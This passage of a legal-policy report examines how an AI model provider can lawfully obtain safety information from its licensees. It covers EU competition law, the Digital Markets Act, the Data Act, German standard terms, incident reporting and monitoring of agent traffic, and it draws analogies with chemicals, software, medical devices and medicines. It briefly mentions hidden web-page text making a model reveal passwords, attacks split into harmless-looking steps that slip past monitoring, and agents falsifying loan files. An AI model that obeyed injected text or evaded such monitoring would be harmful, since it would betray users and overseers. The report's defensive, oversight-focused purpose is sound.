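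The safest approach is to limit who sees the reports. The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors suggest independent trustees or clean teams, whose members have no role in the company's commercial decisions. A's evaluation team could be a clean team that passes on only its conclusion about the risk. Without that separation, even a sensible clause can cause trouble. For example, if the firm must give A ten business days' notice before it adds a new type of tool, A learns about a competitor's product before the market does.

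The guidelines also cover providers that want to use the same reporting clause. They generally allow standard terms if every competitor can take part in drafting them, nobody has to use them and they don't affect prices. A published model clause could meet those conditions, but an agreement to boycott any licensee that rejects it would be much riskier.

Article 102 of the Treaty prohibits companies from abusing a dominant position, for example by imposing unfair terms. The Court of Justice generally presumes dominance at a market share of 50 percent or more, but nobody has settled how to define the market for general-purpose models. If A were dominant, it would need a good reason for each demand and couldn't use the answers to push licensees out of the market.

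The closest precedent concerns Amazon, which ran a marketplace and competed with the sellers on it. In December 2022, the Commission accepted Amazon's promise to stop using independent sellers' non-public data in its own retail business. The Commission didn't find that Amazon had broken the law, so the case shows the Commission's concerns but doesn't establish a rule. German competition law can also apply to a supplier that isn't dominant, when other companies depend on it and have no reasonable alternative. A small company that has built its only product on A's model might count as dependent.

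### Does the Digital Markets Act apply to model providers?

The EU's Digital Markets Act makes a promise like Amazon's a legal duty for large platforms. Under Article 6(2), a designated gatekeeper may not use non-public data from its business users, or from their customers, to compete with those business users. The rule does not stop the gatekeeper from collecting the data, so it could still ask for a licensee's test results as long as it did not use them for its competing products.

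By the end of 2025, the Commission had designated seven gatekeepers, including Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Designation applies only to particular services, such as Google's search engine or Amazon's marketplace, and the Act's list of possible services doesn't include AI models. The rule therefore doesn't appear to cover a company that only supplies models, or a gatekeeper's model licence when it's separate from the designated service.

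The boundary is less clear when a gatekeeper builds its model into a designated service, because Article 6(2) also covers data from services that accompany or support the designated one. Cloud computing services and virtual assistants can also be designated. In November 2025, the Commission began investigating whether to designate Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. If it designated them, it would have to decide whether reselling other companies' models is part of the cloud service.

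### Unfair data terms under the Data Act

The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, protects companies from unfair terms on access to data and its use. Article 13 covers terms that one company imposes on another, meaning the other company tried to negotiate and couldn't influence the content. The company that supplied a term must prove that it didn't impose the term. The article isn't limited to consumers, small companies or data from connected devices.

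A licensee that accepts A's online terms without comment may therefore lose this protection. B should at least object in writing and keep A's reply. The security-testing firm negotiated its licence, so it would struggle to use Article 13 against any term it had managed to change.

An imposed term is unfair if it grossly deviates from good commercial practice in data access and use, contrary to good faith. One of Article 13's two lists of examples contains terms that are always unfair, such as a term giving the company that imposed it the sole right to decide whether the data it receives meets the contract. A therefore can't give itself the sole right to decide whether B's report is complete.

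The other list contains terms that a court will presume unfair unless A shows otherwise. It includes terms that let one company access the other's data in a way that seriously harms the other's legitimate interests, especially when the data contains trade secrets. A clause that let A use B's test records for any purpose would probably be presumed unfair. It would be much more likely to be found fair if it limited use to systemic-risk evaluation and required confidentiality and deletion.

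An unfair term doesn't bind the company on which it was imposed, but the rest of the contract stands if a court can separate the two. Article 13 applies to contracts concluded after 12 September 2025, and will apply to some older long-term contracts from September 2027. The parties can't exclude it by contract, although it's unsettled whether they could avoid it by choosing the law of a non-EU country.

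The pending reform wouldn't help a model provider much here either. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* notes that the reform includes model contract terms for data access and use, which could become a useful reference for good commercial practice. The presidency's note proposes stronger protection of trade secrets. The provisions it would change concern data from connected products, such as cars and machines, and the reasons for refusing to share that data. They wouldn't give a model provider a right to its licensees' data.

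### Standard terms in Germany

National law may further restrict a provider's standard terms. Germany is unusually strict because its courts review standard terms in contracts between businesses as well as those with consumers. Section 305 of the German Civil Code defines standard terms as those a company has drafted for repeated use and presents to the other side. They stop being standard terms only if the parties negotiate them. German courts expect the company to have seriously opened the core of the term to change, and a phone call about it isn't enough.

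Section 307 makes a standard term void if it unreasonably disadvantages the other party, contrary to good faith. A term can fail this test just for being unclear. "The customer shall provide all information relevant to safety" is risky because B can't tell what it has to do. A term requiring a business customer to give notice of listed changes is easier to defend, especially if A pays for the extra work. Under Section 305c, a term doesn't become part of the contract if it is so unusual that B had no reason to expect it. An evaluation duty in the middle of a billing section might be excluded for that reason.

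German courts generally won't reduce an excessive contract term to what would have been lawful. If a provider demands all of a licensee's records, a court won't rewrite the clause to cover only the incident reports, and the provider may end up with nothing. The provider should therefore put each request in a separate clause, so that the others survive if one fails.

A provider can often avoid German law by choosing another, such as Irish law, for a contract between companies in different countries. But the German rules still apply if everything except the choice of law is connected with Germany. Ireland and many other countries leave businesses freer to agree on harsh terms, but the Data Act applies throughout the EU.

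### Six requests to the security-testing firm

Suppose A sends the firm six requests, each more intrusive than the last. The AI Act doesn't require the firm to grant any of them, but a contract may require it to grant most of them.

| Request | Does the AI Act require it? | May a contract require it? | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of connected tools | No | Yes | Types of tools only, kept from A's product staff |
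| User numbers | No | Yes, though exact figures are risky if A competes | Broad ranges, no customer names |
| Incident summaries | No, because the agent doesn't appear to be high-risk | Yes, within the firm's duties of secrecy | No names or unrepaired weaknesses |
| The firm's own test results | No | Yes | Use for evaluation only, private techniques removed |
| New evaluation to A's standard | No, unless the firm becomes a model provider | Probably, if the burden is reasonable | A pays, limited frequency, isolated network |
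| Raw customer transcripts | No | Not as a general duty | Customers' agreement, small redacted sample, no copies |

The list of tools is the easiest request. A can learn what its own tests lacked from entries such as "network scanner" and "password-guessing program", without learning how the firm combines the tools. Updates about unreleased products need more care, for the competition reasons above.

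User numbers look equally harmless, but a competitor can do a lot with exact figures. Suppose the firm charges every customer €2,000 a year and reports 3,000 customers in one quarter and 3,450 in the next. A can calculate that the firm's annual revenue has risen from:

3,000 × €2,000 = €6.0 million to 3,450 × €2,000 = €6.9 million

That is 15 percent growth in three months. A's evaluators would learn almost as much about the risk from a range of 1,000 to 10,000 customers, but its sales team would learn much less.

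An incident summary should describe what the agent did, which tools it used and what harm followed. Leaving out the customer's name may not hide its identity, because "a children's hospital in Luxembourg" identifies it almost as well. The firm can tell A immediately that an incident has happened, but it shouldn't describe a weakness in detail until the customer has repaired it. If personal data has leaked, the firm has to inform its customer without undue delay, and the customer usually has 72 hours to notify the data-protection authority. Both duties apply even if the firm has reported the incident to A. The presidency's note would extend the customer's deadline to 96 hours and require it to notify the authority only of high-risk breaches.

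The firm's test results are mostly its own secrets, so it can agree to share them. Results from tests on an artificial network shouldn't contain customers' data. Detailed run records are more sensitive than the score because they may reveal the firm's attack techniques. The firm could replace each technique with a general description and let A's evaluators inspect the original only if a result looked wrong.

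A new evaluation is different because A asks for work as well as information. If A's standard terms required a customer to run one, a German court might find that A had shifted its own legal burden onto the customer. Payment, a reasonable deadline and a limit on the number of tests would make that finding less likely, but no court has ruled on such a clause. It's also unclear whether Article 13 of the Data Act covers the duty to run a test or only the duty to hand over the results.

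Raw transcripts cause the most legal problems. They can contain personal data, customers' trade secrets and patients' files. The firm is only a processor for much of the personal data, so it needs its customers' permission before it shares that data with A. A clause that demanded every transcript would probably fail under several of these laws.

A also rarely needs them all. If each of the 3,000 customers runs the agent once a week, the firm collects 156,000 records a year. Suppose A is worried about a dangerous behaviour that occurs in 1 percent of runs and wants a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. The number of randomly chosen records, *n*, must satisfy:

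1 − 0.99ⁿ ≥ 0.95, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

A needs 299 records, about 0.2 percent of the total. It needs 2,995 for a behaviour that occurs in one run in a thousand. A would struggle to explain under the GDPR why it needed the other 153,005 records.

The firm could ask customers to volunteer, exclude those bound by professional secrecy, remove names and weaknesses, and let A's evaluators read the sample on the firm's own computers. But a sample that excludes some customers doesn't represent them all, so A might miss a problem that occurs only in hospitals. It is unsettled whether A could rely on legitimate interest for such a sample. Its case would be strongest if it had already tried summaries and artificial tests and could show what they had missed.

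## How else can a provider obtain the information?

Some licensees will refuse a reporting clause, and there are others the provider can't identify. Company A has six other ways to learn about both groups.

| Method | What it yields | What it misses | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Incidents and near misses that someone chooses to report | Licensees that stay silent | A runs the channel, and reporters give their time |
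| Usage analysis | Tools, tasks and apparent human oversight in A's own traffic | Anything outside A's interface | A, plus some loss of privacy for users |
| Tests of typical products | What the model can do with common tools | Private tools and actual harm | A |
| Independent evaluators | Dangerous abilities that A overlooked | Most facts about particular licensees | A provides access, but evaluators may have to fund their own work |
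| Neutral body | Comparable answers from many licensees | Those that don't answer, and the names behind the answers | Providers jointly |
| AI Office | Introductions, and news of incidents reported to authorities | Whatever licensees decline to share | Taxpayers |

### Will licensees report incidents voluntarily?

Measure 9.1 of the European Commission's Code requires signatories to make it easier for downstream companies, users and others to report serious incidents to the signatory or the authorities. Signatories do this by telling those parties about direct reporting channels, "if available", so the measure doesn't clearly oblige A to set up its own. A must also check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, but those sources rarely cover a near miss inside a bank.

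A report from company B can trigger the deadline for A's own report to the AI Office. After a serious cybersecurity breach, for example, A must report within five days of becoming aware that its model was involved. A also needs details from B for its final report, which must analyse the root cause, including the inputs that led to the model's outputs, and is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution. An anonymous form protects a bank employee who reports against the employer's wishes, but A can't ask that person for the logs unless the form allows replies.

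B benefits from using the channel if A then repairs the model, but the report may embarrass B or lead A to block a tool that B sells. A could promise not to suspend a customer merely because of an incident that the customer reported promptly and honestly. Even so, A shouldn't treat the number of reports as a measure of safety, since incidents may have gone unreported in a month without reports.

### What can a provider learn from its own traffic?

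Anthropic published a detailed example, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, in February 2026. The study sampled nearly a million tool calls from the public interface through which other companies' software uses Claude. A tool call is a model's request to use a tool, such as to send an email or run a command. Claude read the calls and estimated how risky each action was, how independently the agent was working and whether a person seemed to be involved. Anthropic's staff worked with grouped results instead of reading individual customers' records.

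Software engineering accounted for almost half of the calls. About 80 percent came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions, and 73 percent appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8 percent of the actions looked irreversible, but in a sample of a million that is still:

0.008 × 1,000,000 = 8,000 actions

Examining calls on the model's interface covers two of the things the provider most needs to know about, tools and autonomy, without licensees having to fill in a form. But Anthropic couldn't link individual calls on this interface into whole sessions, so it would have missed an attack made up of harmless-looking steps. The oversight figures are also estimates, because checks outside the interface may leave no trace and the licensee's instructions to the model may mention an approval step that nobody carries out.

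Protecting privacy also makes rare uses harder to see. Clio, Anthropic's system for this kind of analysis, summarises conversations, groups similar ones and discards groups that are too small. Forty customers with hacking tools would probably show up as a group, but a single customer with a laboratory robot might not. To find that customer, A would need a second process for tracing unusual patterns to accounts, with tighter limits on who may use it and a legal basis under data-protection law.

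The method also covers only the traffic that A can see and may analyse.

### Testing what customers are likely to build

A can use its traffic to decide what to test. Measure 1.2 of the Code requires lighter evaluations throughout a model's life, at trigger points that may depend on user access, computing power or what the model can act on. These evaluations can be automated and don't have to meet the Code's full testing standard. A could run a short test whenever a new type of tool becomes common in its logs, and start a full evaluation only if the score changes substantially.

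Testing ten typical configurations would cost €100,000 plus staff time, based on the earlier estimate of €10,000 per round of 100 hacking tasks. The results should give A a reasonable picture of ordinary coding products, since METR found little difference between its own scaffolds and two commercial ones. The tests wouldn't reproduce the hypothetical security-testing firm's private tools. The Code suggests that signatories document how their tests differ from real conditions, so A should record which kinds of customer product it couldn't imitate.

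Independent evaluators could help A get information from the firm. The Code requires signatories to involve them in a full risk assessment, unless the model is similarly safe to an accepted reference model or the signatory can't find a qualified evaluator. An evaluator could sign confidentiality agreements with both companies, run A's tasks on the firm's agent, and give A only the results and a general description of the tools. The firm may accept this more readily than an inspection by a company that sells a rival agent. But the firm can still refuse, because the Code gives evaluators access to A's model and not to licensees' products.

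For those assessments, A must ensure that evaluators have enough time, computing power and support. Once the model is on the market, A must give some evaluators free access, but the Code doesn't specifically require A to pay for their work. These evaluators may therefore study the risks that interest their funders, which aren't necessarily the ones A knows least about. They may also publish their findings, and A generally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. The firm would want separate terms on publication before giving them access to its tools.

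### Could a neutral body collect the answers?

Barrett and colleagues mention Information Sharing and Analysis Organizations as possible recipients of security details that are too sensitive to publish. Companies use these organizations to exchange information about threats. A similar organization could send one short form each year to the licensees of every participating provider. B would answer once, even if it used three companies' models, and A would learn how many licensees had connected its model to hacking tools without seeing their names or plans.

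The EU's chemicals agency, ECHA, promotes a related tool called use maps. Trade associations describe how companies in their sector typically use chemicals and under what conditions, and suppliers draw on these descriptions in their safety assessments. A banking association could do the same for customer-service agents by listing their usual tools, payment limits and approval steps. This would help A choose test configurations, though A wouldn't learn about any individual bank.

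A neutral body can encourage people to report their own mistakes, as NASA does in US aviation. It collects safety reports from pilots and others and removes their names. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. For AI, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced in March 2025 that its members would share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. But its members are large developers, so the arrangement doesn't collect answers from their customers.

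A voluntary survey can mislead A if the riskiest licensees are the least willing to answer. Suppose 40 of A's 2,000 licensees use hacking tools. A quarter of them respond, compared with 60 percent of the other 1,960. The share of risky licensees among the answers is then:

10 / (10 + 1,176) ≈ 0.8%

The true share is 2 percent. If A applied the survey's share to all its licensees, it would expect about 17 risky ones when there are actually 40. The neutral body could reduce this error by following up with a random sample of the licensees that didn't answer.

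Anonymity also makes it harder for A to act. If the body reports that one licensee has removed every approval step from a laboratory system, A can't block that system without knowing which licensee it is. The participants could agree in advance that the body will identify a licensee after a serious incident and otherwise pass A's questions on to the licensee. Licensees would probably answer less frankly if that exception were broad.

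### What help could the AI Office give?

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* would have let providers seek the AI Office's help when they had to use best efforts to get information from licensees. A sentence marked for a possible recital also suggested that they could ask the Office to "facilitate cooperation and information sharing" with licensees, downstream providers and end-users. The final Code contains neither passage, though it mentions support from the Office for smaller signatories that need help with monitoring or outside evaluations. A large provider can still ask for help, but the Office has no specific duty to respond.

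The Office could bring providers and licensees together, publish a common form or endorse a neutral body. It could also use the incident reports it receives to issue warnings that don't identify the companies involved. Under Measure 2.1, signatories must take account of relevant information from the Office, its scientific panel or initiatives it has endorsed for the purpose. If the Office warned that agents were falsifying loan files, A would therefore have to take account of the warning in its risk assessment, even if B had told A nothing.

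However, licensees may be wary of talking to a regulator. The Office generally can't compel them to answer, and some may fear that a voluntary answer will lead to an investigation. A separate body with its own staff would probably get franker answers, but the Office would be better placed to pass on what authorities already know.

### Who has to report upstream in other industries?

In several industries, companies already know whether they must report problems to the company that made the product or one of its ingredients.

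| Field | Who reports to whom | Trigger | Speed | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals (REACH, Article 34) | Anyone in the supply chain, to the next company up | New hazard information, or doubts about recommended precautions | No fixed deadline | Statute |
| Software and connected devices (Cyber Resilience Act, Article 13(6)) | The product's manufacturer, to the maker or maintainer of a component | A vulnerability in the component | On identifying it | Statute, from December 2027 |
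| Medical devices (Regulation 2017/745, Article 14(5)) | Distributors, to the manufacturer and, where applicable, its representative and the importer | A complaint or report about a suspected incident | Immediately | Statute |
| Medicines | Licensing partners, to each other | Suspected side effects and other safety information | Set by the agreement | Contract, to meet statutory duties |

The first two are the closest to a model licence because the information goes to the supplier of an ingredient or component. Under the medical-device rule, it goes to the maker of the finished device, which in the AI example would be B and not A.

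### Chemicals: report what is new

Article 34 of REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals, requires anyone in the supply chain to pass new information about hazardous properties up the chain, regardless of the use. They must also report information that casts doubt on the precautions in the supplier's safety data sheet, but only for uses the supplier has identified. Distributors must pass both kinds of information further up. The British version of the article appears in *Duty to communicate information on substances and mixtures up the supply chain* (2020).

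The law doesn't define "new". ECHA's *Guidance for downstream users* (2014) suggests that information is new if it:

- did not come from the supplier;
- is not in public databases or literature;
- is relevant to the substance or mixture supplied;
- has good evidence behind it;
- could affect how people manage the risk.

Customers should report such information as soon as they learn of it. They may report only the result at first and negotiate terms for sharing the full study.

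Under a similar rule for AI, the security-testing firm would have to report its agent's high hacking score but could withhold its run records until the two companies agreed on confidentiality. A's documents for customers would serve as the safety data sheet, so they would have to include A's own score.

*Information in the Supply Chain*, a page from Ireland's Health and Safety Authority, explains that under REACH customers have a right to tell their supplier about a use but an obligation to report new hazards. The Chemical Industries Association, a British trade body, advises companies that they needn't answer a supplier's questions about how they use a substance. But if the supplier then doesn't register that use, the customer may have to prepare its own safety report.

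That gives customers a good reason to answer. A could try to copy it by limiting its licence to declared uses and requiring licensees to assess any others. But A would keep its duty under Article 55 whatever the licence provides, whereas REACH itself can shift work to the customer.

### Software: report to whoever maintains the component

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and devices that connect to other devices or networks. Article 13(6) requires a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component to report it to whoever makes or maintains that component. If the manufacturer has developed a fix, it must also share the relevant code or documentation. The duty expressly covers open-source components.

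This law may oblige some AI licensees to report to model providers. The security-testing firm sells software that contains A's weights, which could count as a component under the Act's broad definition. If the firm discovered that hidden text on a web page could make the model reveal passwords, it would arguably have to tell A. The high hacking score alone wouldn't trigger the duty, because the duty covers vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses that an attacker can exploit, and an unexpectedly strong ability isn't one. The duty is less likely to apply to B, whose agent calls a model on A's servers, because the Act covers remote processing mainly when the product's manufacturer developed it or is responsible for its development.

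Article 13 applies from 11 December 2027. It covers products already on the market by then only if someone substantially modifies them. It sets no specific deadline for reporting a vulnerability to the component's maintainer. The separate duty to notify the authorities has applied since 11 September 2026. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must send an early warning within 24 hours, fuller information within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Small companies don't face fines for missing the 24-hour deadline.

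Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* (2026) explains that a customer complaint, a distributor's notice or a media report can trigger these deadlines, so a manufacturer can't postpone them by controlling how news reaches it. The duty also continues after the manufacturer stops supporting the product. By contrast, post-market monitoring as the Code defines it ends when a provider retires a model from the market, even though the firm could go on running its copy for years.

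### Medical devices and medicines: intermediaries and partners

A hospital may complain about a faulty device to the distributor that sold it rather than to a manufacturer abroad. EU law requires the distributor to forward the complaint to the manufacturer immediately and keep a register of complaints, and importers must forward complaints too. The manufacturer then has 15 days to report most serious incidents to the authorities, with shorter limits for deaths and serious public health threats. US law goes further and requires hospitals to report device-related deaths and serious injuries to the manufacturer, normally within ten working days. Hospitals must also report deaths to the regulator.

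For AI models, the obvious equivalents of distributors are cloud companies and download platforms. A cloud company that resells A's model could forward complaints, even if it can't read its customers' traffic. A platform such as Hugging Face could add a reporting button to each model's page and send the reports to the provider. Neither would have to investigate the cause of a reported problem, so this would cost much less than an evaluation.

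Drug companies rely more on contracts. A company that develops a drug often licenses it to partners that sell it in other countries. EU law requires the company with permission to sell the drug to report suspected serious side effects to the European database within 15 days, and non-serious ones within 90. To meet those deadlines, the company and its partners sign safety-data exchange agreements that set out who collects reports, who sends them to the authorities and how quickly they must inform each other. Under the European Medicines Agency's guidance, the reporting period can start when a contractor receives the report, so if the contractor takes five days to forward a serious case, the company may have only ten left.

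Partners have good reason to cooperate because each often needs the other's data to keep selling the drug in its own territory. US law also lets a distributor named on an approved drug's label send serious cases to the holder of the approval within five days, instead of reporting separately to the regulator. A similar choice between reporting to the provider and reporting to the AI Office might suit AI licensees that trust one more than the other, as long as the Office had to pass on the technical facts to the provider.

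### What would carry over to AI models?

The medicines approach would suit a provider with a few dozen known business customers. But B currently needs A's cooperation less than a drug company needs its partner's, because most AI products don't carry comparable reporting duties. If the legislature required B to report serious incidents, B would need A's help to explain them and would have more reason to sign.

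The Cyber Resilience Act's approach is more attractive when downloads are anonymous. A can't send a questionnaire to people it doesn't know, but a company that builds on the weights usually knows whose model it has. A statutory duty could therefore work without A keeping a list of users, if each published model came with a contact address and a version number. The duty would also bind a company that got its copy from someone else and never accepted A's licence. Criminals would still ignore it, and authorities would struggle to detect a company that stayed silent.

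General-purpose use is a greater obstacle to a reporting duty for AI models. A chemical's toxicity is largely the same in every factory, but a model's hacking score depends on its tools and computing budget. Doctors can judge a medical device's malfunction against its intended purpose, whereas a model's refusal of a request may be a fault in one product and a safeguard in another. If licensees had to report anything "new", they would send the provider thousands of ordinary errors. The duty would need a narrower trigger, such as a serious incident, a bypassed safeguard, or a test score for a dangerous ability well above the one the provider published.

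Models also change faster than most chemicals or medicines. Suppose B buys access through a reseller, and each company takes three weeks to pass on a report. The report reaches A after six weeks, and A may have replaced the model by then. Under REACH, companies pass information along one step at a time, which makes sense when a substance stays the same for years. An AI licensee should report directly to the model's provider and copy in the reseller. It should also record the exact model version and the date, because a provider can change the model without changing the product name, and the licensee may not notice.

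Regulators could also borrow from Article 13(25) of the Cyber Resilience Act, which allows market surveillance authorities to ask manufacturers of selected types of product for their lists of software components. The authorities can then share anonymised totals with a joint EU group that assesses how dependent Europe is on particular components. The same method could show how many products contain a given model and what tools they connect it to, but regulators would need a new power under the AI Act to collect those lists from licensees.
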